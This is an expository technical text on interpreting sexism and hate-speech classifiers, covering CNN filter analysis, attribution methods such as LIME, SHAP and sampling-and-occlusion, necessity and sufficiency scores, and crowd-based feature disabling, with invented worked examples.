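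Texts whose labels are consistently wrong by a standard the classifier never saw could show whether it draws distinctions that its labels ignore. Samory and colleagues' data contains some. Waseem and Hovy had labelled all 678 of the re-annotated "hostile" tweets sexist, but the new raters kept that label for 278 and rejected it for 400. If a classifier trained on the old labels, without these tweets, gave clearly higher scores to the 278 than to the 400, it would be drawing such a distinction. One would have to check that gendered words didn't explain the difference, using small edits that make some sentences about women sexist and others no longer sexist. The judges shouldn't know the classifier's output. The nearest existing result is discouraging: the model trained on the old labels scored 0.42 on questionnaire statements. However, that model was only a weighted list of words, with no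 pretraining.

The test also needs judges whom both sides would accept. Such judges should be easy to find for the example of Kat and the bus. They would probably disagree about the sentence on men protecting women, much as annotators do, and a classifier that departed from its labels there would only be switching from one side's use of the word to the other's.

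## Reading the filters of a convolutional network trained on sexist tweets

Testing a classifier on rewritten sentences can show that it follows the wrong rule, but not which rule it follows. A convolutional network offers a fairly direct way to find out, because it scores every short run of words in a text, and anyone who has the trained network can list the phrases that score highest. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, turned this into a careful method and tested it on film, product and business reviews. A year later, Alon Jacovi and Sima Sharifirad used it on a network trained to classify sexism.

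### How a filter scores a text

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The two-word n-grams in the insult "Women are stupid" are "women are" and "are stupid". To score an n-gram, the network joins the vectors of its words end to end into one list of numbers. A filter is a list of weights of the same length. The score is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

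Each filter scores every n-gram in the text, and the network keeps only the highest score per filter. This step is known as max-pooling. If even the highest score is negative, the network replaces it with zero. A final linear layer then multiplies the pooled scores by a table of weights $W$, which has one row per class, and the softmax function turns the resulting class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For n-grams of $\ell$ words, with $w_i$ as the vector of the $i$-th word and $f_j$ as the $j$-th filter:

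$$u_i=[w_i;\dots;w_{i+\ell-1}]\qquad F_{ij}=\langle u_i,f_j\rangle$$

$$p_j=\max\bigl(0,\;\max_i F_{ij}\bigr)\qquad o=\mathrm{softmax}(Wp)$$

The networks in the study were small. They represented each word as a vector of 50 numbers and had 10 or 50 filters, each covering two, three or four words.

An invented filter for two-word n-grams shows the arithmetic. As in the hand-made classifier, "women" is (1, 0, 0) and "stupid" is (0, 2, 0), but the third number now marks negation, so "not" is (0, 0, 1). Every other word is (0, 0, 0). The filter's weights are (0, 1, −3) for the first word and (1, 1.5, 0) for the second.

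| N-gram | From the first word | From the second word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| women are | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| two women | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| are stupid | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| stupid women | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| not stupid | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| stupid, stupid | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The pooled score of the insult is 3, from "are stupid". The neutral mention, "Two women are waiting for the bus", gets 1, and "Women are not stupid" gets 0. Suppose this is the only filter, and the final layer multiplies its pooled score by 2 and subtracts 4 to get the score for "sexist". With the score for the other class fixed at zero, softmax is the same as the sigmoid and gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.02. This classifier avoids the hand-made classifier's mistake about "not", but it still gives 0.88 to the report about the boss, which also contains "are stupid", and 0.998 to "A stupid, stupid film".

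### Dropping the accidental n-grams

The easiest way to explain a prediction of such a network is to list the n-grams that max-pooling selected. But max-pooling always selects the highest-scoring n-gram in a sentence, even if its score is low. For the neutral mention, the list would consist of "two women", which doesn't by itself show that the network counts the mere mention of women as evidence of sexism.

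Jacovi and colleagues call n-grams like this accidental, as opposed to the deliberate ones that a filter scores highly. In one of their examples, a happy customer wrote that a product "fits perfectly" and "offers good protection". Several of the network's ten filters counted towards a negative verdict, but each still had to select an n-gram from the review, and one selected "good protection".

To separate the two kinds, the method first gives each filter a class identity, which is the class that its pooled score raises most:

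$$c_j=\arg\max_k W_{kj}$$

It then looks for a threshold above which the filter's score usually goes with that class. For a threshold $t$, purity is the share of texts scoring at least $t$ that the network assigns to the filter's class:

$$\mathrm{purity}(f_j,t)=\frac{\#\{\text{texts with } p_j\ge t \text{ that the network puts in class } c_j\}}{\#\{\text{texts with } p_j\ge t\}}$$

The threshold is the lowest value at which purity is high enough, and 0.75 worked well in the experiments. Suppose the invented filter is one of several, so that its score alone no longer decides the outcome, and that twenty texts go through the network:

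| Pooled score | Texts | Classified as sexist | Purity with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 8/16 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 8/20 = 0.40 |

The threshold is 2. "Are stupid" passes it and "two women" doesn't, so "two women" disappears from the explanation.

Purity is only a correlation between a filter's score and the network's output, so a score below the threshold might still have influenced the prediction. Jacovi and colleagues tested this with an ablation, setting every pooled score below its filter's threshold to zero and measuring accuracy again. On the film reviews, with purity at 0.75, this removed about 44% of the pooled scores, and accuracy rose slightly. Results were similar on reviews of electronic products. One filter lost 99.99% of its scores without reducing the network's accuracy, so the filter was evidently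 unnecessary.

This is good evidence that the discarded n-grams contributed little, because it comes from changing the network rather than from asking people whether the explanations look right. But average accuracy can stay level while some predictions change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, so the shortened explanation of any one prediction may still be incomplete. The purity level of 0.75 also doesn't suit every network. In a network with more filters, each filter agrees less often with the final classification, so the same level would discard more n-grams.

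Purity is also measured against the network's own classifications, not the annotators' labels. This suits a method meant to describe the network, but it means a filter can be perfectly pure and have nothing to do with the intended category. In a network trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, a filter for "football commentator" might well count as pure.

### Several families of phrases in one filter

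An inner product is a sum, so a filter's score splits exactly into one part per word, as in the table of n-grams above. If $f^{(s)}$ is the portion of the filter that lines up with the $s$-th word of the n-gram:

$$\langle u_i,f\rangle=\sum_{s=1}^{\ell}\bigl\langle w_{i+s-1},\,f^{(s)}\bigr\rangle$$

Jacovi and colleagues call these positions slots. Naming a filter by reading the highest-scoring word for each slot in order works badly. For one filter in the network trained on electronics reviews, those words were "poorly", "displaying" and "landfill", which together would score 10.28. The highest-scoring n-gram that anyone had written was "poorly designed junk", with 7.31. Averaged over all the filters, the best real n-gram scored 30% less than the best combination of words. Nobody writes "poorly displaying landfill", so training never had to correct the score that "displaying" gets in that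 slot, and the score is close to random. A few odd words added to a text could therefore push a filter far beyond its normal range, as the second "stupid" does in the sentence about the film.

So the method works only with n-grams from real texts. It takes those that pass the threshold, treats the slot scores of each as a point in space, and groups the points with the Mean Shift algorithm, which moves each point step by step towards the densest region near it. Points that arrive at the same place form a cluster. Users don't have to choose the number of clusters beforehand.

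In the invented filter, "are stupid" and "stupid women" both score 3, but their slot scores are (0, 3) and (2, 1), so they could fall into separate clusters. The first phrase ends a statement, while the second addresses or describes people. Similarly, a filter trained on business reviews had the class identity "positive" and n-grams that formed two clusters. The larger cluster, with 83% of the n-grams, contained phrases such as "was super intriguing" and "also well worth", where the last word contributes more than either of the others. The other 17% began with "go wrong", as in "go wrong when", and got most of their scores from the first two words.

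"Go wrong" appears in a filter for praise because reviewers nearly always wrote that you "can't go wrong" with something, and the three-word window cut off the "can't". Someone who named the filter from its top n-grams would have called it "enthusiasm" and missed the second family, while someone who saw only the second family would probably have called it "complaints", the opposite of what it contributes to the prediction. Naming the filter correctly requires knowing the class identity and rereading the reviews.

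Jacovi and colleagues say that filters often combine distinct families like this, but they print the clusters of only this one filter and don't count how many others split. Their example shows that it happens but not how often. (Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether single neurons in language models have one meaning or several.) The clustering algorithm groups slot scores without any information about meaning, so the researchers had to interpret the clusters themselves. They described the larger one as a determiner followed by an intensifying adverb and a positive word, which fits "also well worth" only loosely.

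### Phrases that a filter rules out

The filters also suppressed certain phrases. To find them, the researchers took a filter's top-scoring n-grams and searched for low-scoring ones that differed by a single word. This resembles the test in which crowd workers changed a few words of a sexist sentence, but here the near-copies came from a search and the researchers measured one filter's score.

One filter in the electronics network scored "is extremely useful" at 9.5 and "is not useful" at 2.86. The word "useful" contributed 3.96 both times, but "not" in the middle slot subtracted 3.4. "Is extremely limited" scored about as low, at 2.74, because it had no word of praise. To tell the two cases apart, the method removes the negative slot scores and checks whether the remaining total would pass the threshold. If it would, the phrase contained something the filter responds to, and another word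 cancelled it. "Not stupid" is such a case for the invented filter, because without the −3 it would score 3 and pass the threshold of 2.

A list of a filter's top n-grams leaves out the phrases that the filter suppresses. Those phrases help determine what the filter responds to, and therefore whether a name for it fits. For example, a filter that detects praise would have the same top n-grams as one that detects praise only when no negation precedes it.

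The length of the window limits the ability. A two-word filter can't connect "not" with "stupid" in "Women are not at all stupid", because the only two-word n-gram that contains "stupid" is "all stupid", which scores 3.

### Where the three kinds of sexist tweet came from

Sharifirad and Jacovi (2019), in *Learning and Understanding Different Categories of Sexism Using Convolutional Neural Network's Filters*, divided sexism towards women into indirect, sexual and physical categories. They trained a convolutional network to classify sexism, clustered the important n-grams, and interpreted the clusters as semantic categories. They then used the n-grams from each category to improve the classification. They describe the three-page study as preliminary. It appeared at the Widening NLP workshop, whose organisers had asked for two-page extended abstracts (WiNLP, *2nd Call for Papers*).

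How much one can learn from such clusters depends heavily on the categories. Sharifirad and Matwin (2019), in *When a Tweet is Actually Sexist*, started with nine types of online harassment, drawn largely from research on the abuse of feminists. Thirteen people, twelve of them women, sorted 50 tweets into these types. Their agreement was 0.30 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Sharifirad and Matwin then merged the nine types into four and added "not sexist", and the same people reached 0.70.

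They called this a good score, and it does mean that people could apply the new instructions. But merging categories that people confuse removes that confusion by definition, and these raters were doing the task for the second time. The raters also had doubts that no merger could resolve. They thought some tweets were hateful towards women or feminists but not specifically sexist. They wanted to know who had written a tweet and what it was replying to. When it was unclear whether a tweet was aimed at a woman or a man, the instructions were to decide at random.

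Crowd workers then labelled about 3,000 tweets. Sharifirad, Matwin and Jafarpour (2019), in *How is Your Mood When Writing Sexist tweets?*, list 260 tweets of indirect harassment, 417 of sexual harassment, 123 of physical harassment and two threats to publish private information. They dropped the last type because two tweets are too few. The filter study uses the same three remaining categories, with "sexism" in place of "harassment", and its network was most likely trained on these tweets too.

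The definitions depend partly on vocabulary. A tweet is indirect harassment if it expresses a traditional belief about women, shows men as superior, or is "indirectly sexist" and contains no swear words. It is sexual harassment if it contains insults, name-calling or words of anger and violence, or if it pushes someone towards sex. Physical harassment covers threats to women's bodies and remarks about their looks or lack of mental ability. Under these rules, the sentence about men protecting women would be indirect harassment. "Women are stupid" could be sexual harassment because it is an insult, or physical harassment because it concerns mental ability, though it mentions neither sex nor the body.

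### The categories came before the filters

The network could not have shown that sexism comes in these three kinds, because the researchers had fixed the categories before anyone examined its filters. A network trained to sort tweets into three classes has three rows of weights in its final layer, and the class identity of every filter is one of those three. Every filter would therefore fall under "indirect", "sexual" or "physical" whether or not the division made sense.

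If the same 800 tweets were labeled by the day of the week they were posted, a network trained on those labels would also have filters with class identities, such as "Tuesday", and each filter's top n-grams would fall into clusters. These filters and clusters would not be evidence that sexism posted on Tuesdays is a distinct kind of sexism.

The improvement in classification has a similar weakness. N-grams that make a classifier more accurate help predict the label, but they may not express what it means. "Commentator" and "football" helped predict the label in Waseem and Hovy's data, though football is not part of the concept of sexism. A phrase can go with a label because it expresses what the label means, because of how researchers collected the tweets, or because the two users who wrote most of them used it often. In all three cases, the phrase raises accuracy on tweets from the same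 collection.

The tweets behind the three categories offer a likely example. Sharifirad and Matwin found them using 290 hashtags, one of which was for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show. Sharifirad and colleagues later ran a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, on each category. Three of the eight groups for indirect harassment contained "cook", in combinations such as "girl, can, cook, just".

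A filter trained on these tweets might give its highest scores to "girls can't cook". One could name it "women belong in the kitchen", a sexist stereotype that fits the definition of the category, or "criticism of the contestants". Both names fit the top n-grams, and either filter would improve the classifier. Slot scores can help choose between the names and take little computation. If "men can't cook" scores nearly as high, the word "girls" contributes little and the filter is about cooking. If "girls should cook" also scores high, that favours the stereotype. If only "girls can't cook" scores high, people must judge whether it is sexist to say this about two women who have just burnt dinner on television.

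### Could the clusters have come out as nonsense?

The best defence of the study is that the clusters could have failed to make sense. The categories fix how many classes the filters can belong to, but not which phrases the filters respond to. If the network had relied on the habits of a few users, the top n-grams might have been hashtags, user names and odd spellings. The word list for Waseem and Hovy's data revealed this problem in their dataset. This network's filters respond to recognisable insults and stereotypes, so it passed a test that some classifiers would fail, probably including the imaginary weekday network.

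This seems right, though limited, and it is a reason to read the filters of any classifier before using it. The test proves less if a bad network could easily pass it, and here one could pass fairly easily, for two reasons.

A cluster can look sensible because it reflects the vocabulary in the category definitions. If annotators put tweets with insults and name-calling in the sexual category, a filter for that category will respond to insults. The network has then learned a rule from the annotation instructions. This is useful to know, since it could have learned something else, but a list of swear words would have captured the same rule. The network may not even have separated the categories clearly, because "girl" and "bitch" appear among the topic words of all three, including the indirect one.

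The other reason is that people are good at finding sense in results. In their study of emotions, Sharifirad and colleagues trained convolutional networks to rate the anger, fear, joy and sadness in ordinary tweets. The networks were 90% to 93% accurate on test data of that kind. The researchers then applied them to the sexist tweets. Of the 417 tweets in the sexual category, 380 got the highest rating for anger and 390 got the highest rating for joy, so at least 353 must have received both. This overlap looked like a malfunction, but the paper interprets it as a sign that the writers become angry and enjoy harassing women. That may be true of some of them, but a more ordinary explanation is that the networks had seen few tweets like these and reacted to swear words, which people use in both moods.

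A harder test would have the clusters interpreted by people who didn't choose the categories. One could mix the clusters with others from a network trained on shuffled labels, and ask readers who had never seen the definitions to say which clusters belong together and what they have in common. Another team did show word clouds of a network's filters to crowd workers, but for a different purpose. If the readers couldn't tell the real clusters from the shuffled ones, there would be little reason to trust the names. If they could, this would show only that the names are plausible. To find out whether a name also fits the filter, one would have to use it to predict the filter's scores for new phrases, including phrases such as "men can't cook" for which rival names lead to different predictions.

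### Why transformers are harder to read

These networks are unusually easy to examine. Each pooled score comes from one identifiable phrase of a few words and splits exactly into a part for each word. Because the final layer is linear, a filter affects each class score only by adding its weight times its pooled score. Removing the invented filter lowers the insult's score by exactly 2 × 3 = 6, from 2 to −4. The classification might not change, since other filters may respond to the same phrase, but no later layer alters the filter's contribution. Jacovi and colleagues note that even a non-linear final layer would make it much harder to tell which class a filter supports.

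So for this architecture, half of what "matching use" requires takes little work: one can calculate whether the network uses a feature, and how much. It is as hard as ever to tell whether the feature's boundary is the boundary of a concept such as sexism. In some cases the design guarantees that it isn't. For example, the network cannot represent that the insult in the report "My boss told me that women are stupid" is what the boss said. The words from "told" to "stupid" span six words, and the longest filter in the reviews study covered four, so no filter of that length could contain both. A separate filter could respond to "told me that" and count against the label "sexist". But the final layer only adds the filters' contributions, so this filter would lower the score of "My boss told me that I was late. Women are stupid" by the same amount.

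Transformers adjust each word's vector to the words around it, and convolutional filters can still be put on top. *Sexism Identification in Tweets and Gabs using Deep Neural Networks* (Kalra and Zubiaga, 2021) uses convolutional networks with BERT. If the filters run over the vectors that BERT produces, the formulas stay the same, and each score still splits into one part per position. But a position no longer represents only its own word. The vector at "stupid" may now also carry information about "boss" and "told".

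In the invented example, suppose a transformer leaves "stupid" at (0, 2, 0) in the insult but changes it to (0, 0.4, 0) in the report, and leaves the other words alone. The filter's second slot then gives "stupid" a score of 3 in the insult and 0.6 in the report. The highest-scoring phrase in the report is now "that women", with a score of 1, and the report's probability of being labeled "sexist" falls from 0.88 to 0.12. A classifier of this kind can therefore, in principle, tell an insult from a report of one.

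However, nobody can look up what the filter responds to, because a word such as "stupid" has a different vector in every sentence and so no longer has a fixed score for each slot. A researcher can still read the passages on which the filter scores highest, but the slot scores no longer show whether the cause was the word at that position or information the transformer added from elsewhere in the text.

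## Scoring single words: group names in hate speech classifiers

A transformer mixes information from the whole sentence into each word's vector, so researchers can't look up how much a given word raises the score. They can, however, change the text and run the classifier again. An attribution score measures how much one word contributed to one prediction, and many ways of computing it are versions of this experiment.

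The simplest way to score a word is to delete it and measure how far the probability falls. Deleting "women" from "Women are stupid" lowers the hand-made classifier's probability from 0.88 to 0.12, so "women" scores 0.76. The score may be high because the classifier treats any mention of women as abuse, in which case it will also flag the sentence about the two women at the bus stop. Or it may be high because the classifier correctly requires a sexist remark to have a target, since "are stupid" could be about anything. A developer would want to repair only the first kind of classifier.

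### LIME and SHAP

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, is one of two popular methods that delete words in many combinations. It makes copies of a text with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from the words present, with copies closer to the original counting more in the fit. Each word's score is its weight in the formula.

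SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A word's SHAP value is the average change in the classifier's output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the sentence's words one at a time. In practice, software estimates this average from a sample of combinations. For the hand-made classifier, adding "women" before "stupid" changes nothing and adding it afterwards raises the probability by 0.76, so the SHAP value of "women" is 0.38.

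The table compares the hand-made classifier with two others. One flags every sentence that contains "women". The other starts with a score of 0.12 and adds 0.38 each for "women" and "stupid", whatever else the sentence contains.

| | Hand-made classifier | Flags "women" | Adds the words up |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Women are stupid" | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The same without "women" | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
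| "Two women are waiting for the bus" | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Deletion score of "women" in the insult | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| SHAP value of "women" in the insult | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

Deletion gives the same score for the first two classifiers, and SHAP gives the same value for the first and third, but all three differ on the neutral sentence.

In *Interpretable Sexism Detection with Explainable Transformers* (2025), Rayhana, Shajalal and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier trained on the SemEval sexism data. One of the two posts they show was not sexist, and the classifier labelled it correctly. LIME gave "women" the largest weight towards "sexist" and "computer" the largest weight against it. The post contained no sexist remark that women could be the target of, so the score for "women" looks more like a reaction to the mere mention of the word. Rayhana and colleagues write that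 people who see such an explanation will understand why a text is or isn't sexist. This claim about plausibility is odd here, because mentioning a computer doesn't make a post less sexist.

SHAP values can also be used to grade how sexist a post is. One way is to average each word's value over a dataset, then add up the averages for the words in a new post. This grade ignores how the words combine, so "Women are stupid" and "It is stupid that women earn less" would get similar grades.

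### Giving a word new surroundings

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used a method called sampling and occlusion, which goes some way towards separating the two readings. To score a word in a post:

1. Keep the word and have a language model write new words around it. Kennedy and colleagues used 20 samples, each with a window of 20 words.
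2. Run the classifier on each version and record its raw score for "hate", before the conversion to a probability.
3. Replace the word with a blank in each version and run the classifier again.
4. Average the differences.

In symbols, with $s$ for the raw score, $x\setminus p$ for the post with the word or phrase $p$ blanked out, and $x_\delta$ for the sampled surroundings:

$$\phi(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x_\delta}\bigl[s(x)-s(x\setminus p)\bigr]$$

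Suppose the language model generates four sentences from the insult: "Women are stupid", "Women are tall", "Women are late" and "Women are here". The hand-made classifier gives the first a raw score of 2 and the others −2. With "women" blanked out, all four get −2. The differences are 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average to a score of 1. For the classifier that flags every mention of women, every difference would be 4, so the score would be 4. A high score is therefore better evidence than a high plain deletion score that a classifier responds to the word itself. But the score still depends on the language model, because if the model mostly generated insults after "women are", the two classifiers would again get similar scores.

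Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, 2,027 of them labelled hateful, and averaged each word's score over the test posts. About half of the top 20 words were slurs, but the list also included "mosques", "jews", "islam", "homosexuality" and "mexican", with "muslim" in twentieth place. "Women" and "black" were not in the top 20, but both had large weights in a simpler model, a logistic regression. The researchers picked 25 group names from the simpler model's top words, including "women", "black" and "muslim", and used the full list in their later tests of the Gab classifiers.

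BERT's top 20 also contained "nihon", "niro" and "nitrous". BERT splits uncommon words into pieces, and these three begin with the same two letters as the slur at the top of the list, so the classifier probably scored them highly because they share a piece with it, not because of their meaning.

To see how the group names affected predictions, the researchers ran the BERT classifier on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained them. They assumed that the articles were free of hate speech, apart from quotations. BERT flagged 22.2% of the articles as hateful. One flagged passage, about ethnic hatred among Africans, included the phrase "black against black".

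### A penalty for relying on group names

Kennedy and colleagues took the measure of error that training normally reduces, $\mathcal{L}'$, and added a penalty for every group name in a post whose score was far from zero:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}'+\alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}\phi(w)^2$$

Here $S$ is the list of 25 names and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. For comparison, they also trained BERT on posts with the names removed, and with a penalty on plain occlusion, which blanks out the name but leaves its surroundings alone. These are averages over ten training runs:

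| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.679 | 22.2% |
| Group names removed | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.634 | 10.2% |
| Plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.641 | 10.6% |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.695 | 16.8% |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 1 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.667 | 9.9% |

Removing the names cut false positives on news by more than half, so the classifier had evidently been treating the names themselves as signs of hate. But recall on Gab fell from 0.67 to 0.60, so the names had also helped it find real hate speech.

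The weak penalty raised accuracy on the news articles from 77.8% to 83.2%. F1 also rose, but by less than the usual variation between runs, so the rise may be noise. The strong penalty raised accuracy on news to 90.1%, about as high as removing the names did, and lowered F1 much less. For a second classifier, trained on the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the researchers used only ten of the names and 5,000 articles that contained them. This classifier was already right on 92.3% of these articles, so it had less room to improve, and the penalty raised its accuracy to 95.4% at best.

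The invented classifiers suggest why sampling helps. Plain occlusion gives "women" a score of 4 in the insult for both the hand-made classifier and the one that flags every mention, so the penalty is 16 for both. With the four sampled sentences, the penalty falls to 1 for the hand-made classifier and stays at 16 for the other. Training can then discourage a classifier from reacting to the name itself, while mostly leaving it free to use the name in combination with an insult.

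Kennedy and colleagues also report that "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words after training with the penalty. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the penalty applied to the score used for this ranking. The news articles are a better check. The words that rose into the top 20 included "poisoned", "infection" and "rotting", which the researchers take as a sign that the classifier had learned from the context of group names. However, "alive", "ought" and "stayed" also entered the top 20, with "stayed" rising 5,606 places.

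The method also depends on people to write the list of names. The list includes "women" and "woman" but not "girls", so a classifier could keep treating "girls" as a sign of abuse without any penalty.

### Necessity and sufficiency

One number can't express both readings, so Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, gave each word two. Necessity is the chance that a flagged text stops being flagged when something else replaces the word. Sufficiency is the chance that an unflagged text becomes flagged when the word goes in. Writing $w$ for the word, and considering only texts similar to the original:

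$$N=P(\text{not flagged after replacing } w \mid w \text{ present, flagged})$$

$$S=P(\text{flagged after inserting } w \mid w \text{ absent, not flagged})$$

Their example is "I hate women". A good hate speech classifier should give "women" fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, and low sufficiency, because most sentences that mention women are harmless. When the replacement words are harmless, the hand-made classifier gives "women" in this example a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. For the classifier that flags every mention, both are 1.

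To estimate the scores, Balkır and colleagues blanked out random sets of words and had a language model fill the gaps, about 100 times per word. The gaps included the word being scored when they measured necessity, and only other words when they measured sufficiency. Filling the gaps avoids broken sentences like "are stupid", which a classifier may react to merely because they differ from its training data. "I hate women", for example, became "I hate crying" and "I hate surprises". The researchers had further trained the language model on only harmless texts to make it less likely to write abuse around "women", because the classifier's reaction to such abuse would have made "women" look sufficient.

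They tested six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets with either "hate" or broader "abuse" labels. The necessity, sufficiency and SHAP columns below are averages for the word "women" in hateful sentences. The last two columns come from separate test sentences, such as neutral or friendly remarks about women, and "You make me sick."

| Training data | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | Harmless remarks about women flagged | Abuse of individuals flagged |
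|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter A, hate | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% | 15% |
| Twitter A, abuse | 0.54 | 0.34 | −0.07 | 2% | 72% |
| Twitter B, hate | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 2% | 18% |
| Twitter B, abuse | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 31% | 28% |
| Reddit, hate | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 36% | 0% |
| Reddit, abuse | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 42% | 61% |

The three classifiers with the highest sufficiency for "women" were the three that often flagged harmless remarks about women. Necessity is less informative. The classifiers at the two extremes behaved as expected, but three classifiers with a necessity of 0.82 flagged 15%, 28% and 61% of the abuse aimed at individuals. (For a classifier of abuse in general, flagging "You make me sick" is correct. The Twitter A abuse classifier also flagged 37% of complaints about objects, like "I really can't stand cauliflower", which is not.)

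The Reddit hate classifier again shows that the two readings can both be true. It flagged no abuse of individuals, so it did require the target to be a group, but it also flagged more than a third of the harmless remarks about women.

Balkır and colleagues argue that SHAP and LIME miss such differences. For "women", SHAP does about as well as sufficiency, ranking the same three classifiers highest in the same order. It does worse for "Muslims", where its scores for the two Twitter abuse classifiers were 0.39 and 0.37, although one flagged 78% of harmless remarks about Muslims and the other 22%. Their sufficiency scores were 0.82 and 0.41. LIME gave "women" nearly the same score for the Twitter A abuse classifier and the Reddit hate classifier, whose errors were almost opposite.

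### The words that people highlight

Researchers can also compare attribution scores with people's reasons for choosing a label. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab and had three crowd workers label each as hateful, offensive or normal. For hateful and offensive posts, workers also highlighted the words that justified the label, about 5.5 per post. The researchers compared these with the five words in each post that scored highest for each classifier. The scores came from LIME or from the classifier's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to a combined vector.

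Plausibility was the overlap with the highlighted words. For faithfulness, they measured the effect of erasing the five words and of keeping only those words. If $m(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class and $r$ is the set of five words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (Sufficiency here differs from Balkır and colleagues' measure of the same name, which is high when a word is enough.) If an explanation of the hand-made classifier's output for the insult includes only "stupid", comprehensiveness is high at 0.76, but sufficiency is also 0.76, which is too high. Adding "women" to the explanation lowers sufficiency to 0.

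The most plausible explanations were not the most faithful. Explanations from a recurrent network trained to attend to the highlighted words overlapped with those words the most, with an F1 of 0.51, but their comprehensiveness was only 0.28. BERT trained the same way and explained by LIME had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.50, and an overlap of 0.45. Without that training, BERT's overlap was slightly higher, at 0.47.

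Newer methods show the same split. In the *Disagreeing Rationales* experiments on these posts, the classifier with the highest overlap, 0.68, had a comprehensiveness of 0.41, while the one with the highest comprehensiveness, 0.48, had an overlap of 0.50. The paper also questions whether human highlights are a good standard, since agreement on which words to highlight was only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha. In a Portuguese dataset, annotators agreed more on the labels (0.75) than on the words (0.62). Given "Women are stupid", for example, one person might highlight only the insult, while another might include "Women" as part of the reason.

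### Do the scores hold up?

The 2020 and 2022 results come from old classifiers, and their error rates are weak evidence of how often current classifiers make mistakes. The scoring methods are still in use, and recent tests of them have had mixed results.

Different methods often pick out different words. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, compared the word rankings of four methods using Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The closest pair reached about 0.45, while LIME's agreement with the other three was near zero or negative. On the HateXplain posts, removing LIME's top words lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.25, compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each word as the text gradually replaces a blank input. This comparison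 puts LIME at a disadvantage, because it had only 128 altered copies per text and a lower cap on how many words it could pick. The scores also came from separately trained classifiers. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also found that SHAP concentrated credit on single words while integrated gradients spread it out, but they looked at selected examples and didn't test which method was more faithful.

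Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether a high score for a group name indicates a biased prediction. They replaced the name with that of another group and checked whether the probability changed more when the score was higher. Of the 16 variants of scoring methods they compared, simple occlusion and some gradient methods did well. In one test with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, swapping groups changed the probability by about 5 percentage points for the half of predictions with the highest scores and by 0.1 points for the other half. Asking the model whether stereotypes had influenced its answers was not a substitute for these scores. It answered yes for 86 of 4,000, and swapping groups affected those answers less than the rest.

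The scores were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several classifiers. Swapping the group names in sample texts and measuring the change in each classifier's output was more reliable and often took less compute.

Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers with penalties like those Kennedy and colleagues used, and found that they often reduced bias. But after training with a penalty on attention scores, those scores became much worse at revealing the remaining bias, while occlusion still worked. A low score after such training should therefore be checked with a different method or with ordinary sentences about the group.

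Even swapping group names can give misleading results for sexism classifiers, because any change in the output counts as bias. That rule makes sense for a classifier of toxic comments. But the SemEval guidelines define sexism as abuse directed at women, so a classifier that flags "Women are stupid" and not "Men are stupid" is following them. Samory and colleagues' codebook also covers sexism against men, so the same difference could be an error under that definition.

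## Crowd workers decide which learned features belong to abuse

An attribution score can show that a classifier relied on the word "women", but someone still has to decide whether it should have. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) left that decision to crowd workers, who looked at pictures of what a network had learned. The researchers then switched off the parts the workers thought irrelevant to the task.

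### Thirty word clouds

The networks were convolutional, with ten filters for two-word phrases, ten for three-word phrases and ten for four-word phrases. Each filter's pooled score was one feature, so a network had 30 features. For each feature, the researchers made a word cloud of the phrases that max-pooling had selected in the training texts, with higher-scoring phrases in larger type. Phrases selected by accident also appeared, but in small type.

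Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk said which class each cloud fitted. For abuse, they could choose "abusive", "non-abusive" or "it could be either". If the majority didn't choose the class that the network's weights favoured, the researchers disabled the feature. A feature could be disabled because it seemed to indicate the other class or because it seemed unrelated to the task.

Disabling a feature means multiplying its weights in the last layer by zero:

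$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl((W\odot Q)f+b\bigr)$$

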